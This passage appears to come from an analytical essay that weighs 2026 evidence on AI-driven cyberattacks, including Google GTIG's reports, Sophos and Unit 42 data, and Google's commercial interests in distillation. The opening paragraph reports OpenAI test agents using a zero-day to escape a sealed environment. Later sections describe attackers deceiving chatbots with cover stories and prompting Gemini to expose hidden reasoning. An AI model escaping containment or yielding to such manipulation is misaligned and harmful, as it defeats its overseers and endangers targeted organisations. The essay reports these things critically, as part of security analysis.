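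This contradicts Hutchins's claim that AI attacks still need a human in the loop, at least for the steps from studying a patch to running an exploit. The evidence against the claim about reasoning is stronger. During a test, OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to escape from a sealed research environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Ross McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, considered this and similar incidents at Anthropic the best evidence so far that a model can find a zero-day and use it to move through an organisation's systems. The incidents were accidents during testing, not criminal attacks, but they showed that the models could do this.

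Other parts of Hutchins's argument still hold. People built exploit_agent, as Hutchins had said they would have to. Open-source tools such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI soon met the condition that somebody make such systems available, though their developers intended them for testing an organisation's own security. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by GTIG and Mandiant, gives advice on defending against these tools. The FBI later warned, on 13 November, that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. The warning supports GTIG's account of the wider trend, but not its claims about exploit_agent.

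GTIG also agreed with Hutchins that the methods were familiar. Attackers still used stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, and Hultquist said they mostly weren't using "new groundbreaking methods". GTIG added that the AI systems left obvious traces and were easier to detect, though it expected them to become stealthier. Nothing in these accounts suggests that exploit_agent could evade behavioural detection.

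Hutchins's argument is weakest on speed. He had said that volume was never a problem for malware authors, who controlled millions of infected machines long before generative AI. But a patch protects only those who install it in time. Within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Three days later, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers had probably used AI to write their exploits too. A company that normally takes a week to install patches would have patched too late, even though the attack involved nothing new.

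Other figures are harder to interpret. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that attackers had exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase fits GTIG's argument, but one month's count can't establish that AI caused it. Otto also reported that hundreds of supposed exploits for two PHP flaws appeared within days of the patches' release in October. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, much like the malware from Hutchins's beginner test.

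### How the November report was received

In a statement with the report, Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Otto described the operation as an attack without human involvement at any stage, but the GTIG sentence Otto quoted was narrower. It covered finding and exploiting flaws but not everything an intruder does afterwards. The page title of Udinmwen (2026), *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes*, called the system "fully autonomous AI malware" and credited it with removing rival attackers. However, exploit_agent ran on the operator's own server, and Riley attributed the removal of rivals' webshells to separate scripts.

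Otto quoted nobody outside Google, so the article included no independent view of the evidence. Riley reported another finding, to which most coverage gave little attention. A commercial contractor was using Gemini, Google's own product, to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That figure is the platform's intended capacity and does not show how many accounts were active.

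In the wider argument about "machine speed" attacks, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* responded to another article by Hutchins. It agreed that basic measures such as dividing up networks and changing passwords still work. But it accused Hutchins of selectively accepting the security company CrowdStrike's figures on how fast intruders move while rejecting its figure of an 89% yearly rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. Both came from the same company's data and had the same possible biases.

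### What Sophos and Unit 42 found

Two security companies published figures that help show how common AI attacks were among their customers. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed cases from its managed detection and response service, which monitors customers' networks and deals with intrusions. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, started with a collection of malware and checked how much of it had reached customers.

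| | Sophos | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | Customer cases tagged for AI | Malware files with any connection to AI |
| Period of the customer data | July 2025 to June 2026 | December 2024 to June 2025 for computers |
| Starting number | 86 cases | 405 files |
| Result | 34 confirmed, plus 4 found separately | 12 found on protected computers, all blocked |

Of the 52 cases that Sophos rejected, 25 involved harmless developer tools that had set off alarms, and 27 contained an AI-related keyword only by chance. Thirty of the remaining 38 cases involved fake AI software, most often posing as Anthropic's Claude. Typically, victims searched for an AI tool, landed on a fake site and followed its instructions to run a command that installed malware. These attackers used the promise of AI software to lure victims, but didn't necessarily use AI themselves. *How AI is reshaping the threat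 landscape* (Scholes, 2026) reported the same pattern among Expel's customers in early 2026.

Only three of the 38 cases involved attackers using AI as a tool. The tagging system caught none of them, and all three were among the four cases that Sophos's analysts had found separately. This seriously limits how well the 34 confirmed cases can be used to estimate how often attackers use AI. A well-written phishing email or an ordinary-looking script may show no sign of a model's help, so the true number could be much higher.

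The three cases also show what stronger evidence than GTIG's might look like. In one, Sophos found the source code for a program that gave attackers remote control of victims' computers, and its development history listed contributions from both Claude and a human. In a separate ransomware attack, Sophos found explanatory comments similar to those in GTIG's zero-day script, but it called the evidence circumstantial and warned against treating it as proof that AI wrote the ransomware. GTIG was more confident about its case, perhaps because of the indicators that Hultquist declined to discuss.

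Sophos did not confirm any cases of runtime use of an LLM or of an AI agent running an attack with minimal human involvement. But its data end in June 2026, before the attacks with ARTEX that the FBI described and before GTIG discovered exploit_agent. Sophos acknowledged that a few months is a long time in this field.

Unit 42's figures look even more reassuring, since about 97% of its samples never appeared on a protected computer. Many were research projects or tests of security products. The 12 exceptions included eight versions of FunkSec (Unit 42 wrote "seven" but listed eight), ransomware that researchers believe was written partly with AI. The most widespread was a fake recipe application, which reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 concluded that existing defences work because AI changes how people write malware but not what the malware does, which is essentially Hutchins's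 argument.

However, the study was poorly suited to testing GTIG's more recent claims. Its data from customers' computers ended 14 months before publication, before Ukraine reported PROMPTSTEAL and before GTIG found HONESTCUE. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files. A program that successfully rewrote itself would produce a different file each time, so the search could miss the kind of malware that PROMPTFLUX's author was trying to create. It could also miss a system like exploit_agent, which attacks from its operator's server. Every computer in the study ran Palo Alto Networks' software, so the perfect blocking rate does not show what would happen on unprotected machines.

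Unit 42's own leaders were much less reassuring about attacks in 2026. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, who heads the team, called AI "a generational shift in cybersecurity". He described an attacker who had used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in less than ten hours, and estimated that the same work would once have taken at least ten days. This was a single case, still under investigation at the time. It is compatible with the malware study, which covered an earlier period and counted files rather than intrusions.

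## Google's commercial interest in the findings

Google tracks hackers, sells protection against them and owns an AI model that some of them use. This gives outsiders grounds to suspect that GTIG raises alarm to sell Google's security products, that its reports advertise Gemini's safeguards over open models, and that they present harm to Google's business as a security threat. Journalists have published the complaint about business harm and named Google in it. Hutchins accused companies in general of overstating weak AI malware. The claim that GTIG's reports work as advertising is mostly inferred from Google's own documents.

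### Alarm as advertising

Google has a large security business. Its main products and services appear in deSouza (2026), in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, a launch announcement by Google Cloud's chief operating officer:

- Mandiant, whose staff investigate break-ins and advise companies on security.
- Wiz, which maps a company's cloud systems and shows which of them attackers could reach.
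- Google Security Operations, which helps security teams detect and investigate attacks.
- CodeMender, an AI agent that finds flaws in software and writes fixes for them.

Google bought Mandiant and Wiz, as Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster* noted. Google's new product, AI Threat Defense, combines them with CodeMender and Gemini.

All five *AI Threat Tracker* reports have a link above the findings where readers can get a demo of Google Threat Intelligence, a commercial service with almost the same name as the group. The link is weak evidence of a commercial motive because it is probably a standing banner that Google puts on all its threat research. It contains the same marketing code, apparently from 2025, in both the September and November 2026 reports.

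Google promoted its own tools more directly in the May 2026 report than in February's. In February, it mentioned Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, and CodeMender only in the closing pages. In May, it also cited them in the opening summary, a few paragraphs below the zero-day, as proof that AI can be "a powerful tool for defenders". Google launched AI Threat Defense 16 days later. The announcement doesn't cite GTIG's report, and a product of that size takes far longer than 16 days to build, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

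A July newsletter for corporate security chiefs, deSouza (2026) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, provides better evidence. It opens by describing the zero-day GTIG reported as "built entirely with AI", though GTIG had claimed only that a model supported the work, and then promotes AI Threat Defense. The newsletter also drops GTIG's "may have" and tells customers that Google had disrupted the criminals' plans before launch. Both changes made the finding more useful for selling the product.

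In November, Google published a short advertising post that lists GTIG as its author. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promises to show how attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks and how AI Threat Defense uses Gemini against them. Its title echoes the product's slogan, which is also the title of Google Cloud's *Outpace adversaries in the AI era*. Mancini (2026), in The Hill, quoted Google's line about an "era of autonomous attacks" and its description of the product. GTIG's John Hultquist added that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. The Hill also reported that GTIG's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, which is probably less autonomy than the slogan would lead a reader to imagine.

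The best reply is that GTIG's tone has changed much more than Google's incentives. Google already owned Mandiant in January 2025, when GTIG concluded that AI was not yet a game-changer, and it was still selling security services in February 2026, when GTIG reported no breakthroughs. Google's marketing has also sometimes been milder than GTIG's research. GTIG opened its PROMPTFLUX report by saying that attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware. The same day, Sandra Joyce (2025) told customers in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" it. Joyce runs Google's threat intelligence business, so if the motive were simply sales, her description should have been the more alarming one.

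The clearest exaggeration is in deSouza's sales newsletter, which GTIG did not write. But GTIG can't fully separate itself from the marketing, because it put its name on the November post.

### Gemini's safeguards and open models

In the Axios interview about PROMPTSTEAL, Billy Leonard contrasted Gemini's guardrails with those of open models, which attackers might weaken. In May 2026 Google wrote that the most advanced models, known as frontier models, "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", and said the weakness was in the software around them, including open-source libraries. A customer choosing between Gemini and a free model could read both remarks as recommending Gemini.

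Leonard's point is technically sound. No prominent critic seems to have accused GTIG of using it to promote Gemini, and the reports would make a poor advertisement. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all send requests to Gemini. PROMPTSPY is a malicious Android program that describes the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap and swipe. Google admitted that HONESTCUE's prompts would probably not look malicious on their own, so a safeguard that checks prompts would have trouble stopping it. Google also reported that criminals had got past the safeguards of several chatbots, including Gemini, to produce fake repair instructions that installed malware on Macs.

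The reports give less information about whether Google's countermeasures work. The February 2026 report states eight times, almost always in the same words, that Google had taken action against an attacker by disabling the associated assets. Google usually adds that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has strengthened the model so that it can refuse such requests in future.

Joyce's newsletter included this assurance even when discussing PROMPTSTEAL, which used Alibaba's Qwen, so a stronger Gemini would not have stopped it. At most, the change could discourage attackers from building a version that used Gemini. The assurance reads like standard text that someone added without checking whether it applied.

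Outsiders can verify very little of this. Google doesn't publish how many accounts it closed or how many of the attackers came back with new ones. Its own evidence suggests that returning may be easy. PROMPTSPY's operators can send infected phones a new Gemini key when Google blocks the old one, and other attackers use software that registers accounts automatically.

Google's claims that it has strengthened its model are slightly easier to test. GTIG printed several of HONESTCUE's prompts in full, and anyone can enter them into today's Gemini. But a refusal alone would not show that Google had changed anything, because the tester would also need to try the prompts on the older model.

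Another reason for caution is that attackers have evidently kept trying to deceive Gemini with cover stories. Joyce wrote that the attacker who posed as a hacking contestant in 2025 kept using that story for several weeks, and that Google had since strengthened the model against "these types of attacks". In February and May 2026, Google described state-backed groups that posed as security researchers and auditors. It said that the activity in February had triggered safety responses, but it didn't report how often Gemini complied in the later cases.

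### Distillation as a security threat

In its February 2026 report, GTIG put distillation first in both the title and the findings, ahead of any government hackers. Copying a model this way costs a fraction of what the original cost and requires no break-in, because the model's owner sells access to its answers.

GTIG's example was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini works through hard problems in a long internal text but normally shows users only a summary. The senders told Gemini to write this internal text in the user's language, apparently to make it reveal the full reasoning. GTIG inferred from the wide range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

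GTIG attributed distillation attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. It also wrote that distillation does not typically put average users at risk, because it doesn't threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of AI services. Security professionals commonly define their field as the protection of those three properties. By that definition, GTIG had opened a security report with a mainly commercial problem.

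The report argues that rivals once had to hack a company to steal its trade secrets but can now extract some of the same value through a paid account. Google called this intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service, and its *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* called it "a type of corporate espionage". Google also argued that others should care, because a bank's specialised model could be a target and someone could copy a coding model to run it without safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Hultquist made a similar point about smaller companies, especially those that had trained models on sensitive business data.

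Journalists mostly responded with mockery. Tangermann's *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission*, in Futurism, called the complaint "a glaring double standard" because Google had trained Gemini on material it took from the web without asking. Computer Weekly raised the same objection to American AI developers in general. The charge of hypocrisy is fair against Google's moral language, but it doesn't show that the campaign was harmless or that GTIG misdescribed it. Google's report objected to distillation without permission, and acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses and that Google Cloud sells tools for it.

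Legal scholars have challenged the word "theft" itself. A year before GTIG's report, Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argued that AI companies probably own no rights in what their models produce, so a ban on using the output to build a competitor may be unenforceable. They found that no developer had yet gone to court for damages or an injunction under such terms. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, named Google among the companies reporting distillation and went through the possible legal grounds:

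- **Copyright** doesn't fit, because distillation can't copy a model's software, and an AI system can't be the author of its answers.
- **Patents** don't fit either, because learning from answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.
- **Trade secrets** are a poor match, since anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.
- **Computer fraud law** may apply when someone uses false accounts to get around a block, but breaking the terms of service is generally not enough.

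Sokhansanj allowed that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain full, non-public chains of reasoning, but saw no evidence of this. The senders in GTIG's example were after exactly that material. According to Google, they failed, so the campaign shows an attempt to get something that might count as a trade secret but leaves the legal question open.

The number of exchanges also matters. Sokhansanj cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of these, which Sokhansanj thought might be close to ordinary industry practice. The campaign GTIG reported was about that size, although Google mentioned many other attempts without giving a total.

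Other writers treat distillation as a national concern. Just Security published an article calling for a series of US legal measures in response, which quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's rapid progress in AI to "theft via distillation". That argument concerns Chinese competitors, but GTIG's February report did not say which countries the companies and researchers it described came from, or give an example of anyone using a copy of Gemini in an attack. Sokhansanj wanted the government to find out whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities or removes safeguards before adopting stronger measures, and warned that new rights over model outputs would favour AI companies over the public.

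This is the best-supported complaint about Google's interests, and much of the support comes from Google's own report. GTIG presented a dispute with competitors in the same format, and with the same word "attack", that it uses for Russian and North Korean hackers, though it did not hide who the senders were or who was at risk.

### Motives and evidence

Google's commercial interest in its findings is a reason to check them, and it matters most when outsiders can't. Google benefited from the publicity around PROMPTSTEAL, but CERT-UA had described it first. ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, and GTIG credited ESET before adding its own analysis, so Google's incentives can't have created either finding. They are a better reason to doubt the conclusion that AI helped find the zero-day, because GTIG withheld some of the evidence for it.

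Commercial interest can also distort a set of reports even if every sentence is true, because GTIG chooses which cases to publish, which one to put in the title, and how early to state the caveat. Checking the published cases would not reveal what Google left out.

The same caution applies to many of GTIG's critics. Hutchins, Sancho and Kraemer all work for companies that sell security products or services, and such companies can profit from alarm but also from reassurance that what they already sell is enough. Unit 42's perfect blocking rate helps Palo Alto Networks commercially, just as findings of autonomous attacks help Google. Hutchins's technical objections to PROMPTFLUX should still be judged by how the program works.

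Google could reduce the need for trust without teaching attackers much:

| Google's claim | Disclosure that would help outsiders check it |
|---|---|
| AI supported the discovery of the zero-day | The full script, shared in confidence with independent researchers |
| Gemini now refuses requests that used to work | Refusal rates for the same prompts before and after the change |
| Google disabled the attackers' accounts | The number of accounts, and how many attackers returned |
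| Companies and researchers tried to copy Gemini | The number of accounts, any use of false identities, and whether any hidden reasoning leaked |

Some of this has precedents. Google let the former NSA official Rob Joyce see the zero-day findings before publication, so it could do the same for researchers with no ties to the company and let them publish their own conclusions. Anthropic gave the number of fraudulent accounts in its distillation cases and named the laboratories. GTIG offered registered users a free collection of technical traces from the February attacks, of the kind security teams use to search their own networks.

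Google could also hold its advertising, including newsletters like deSouza's, to GTIG's wording.
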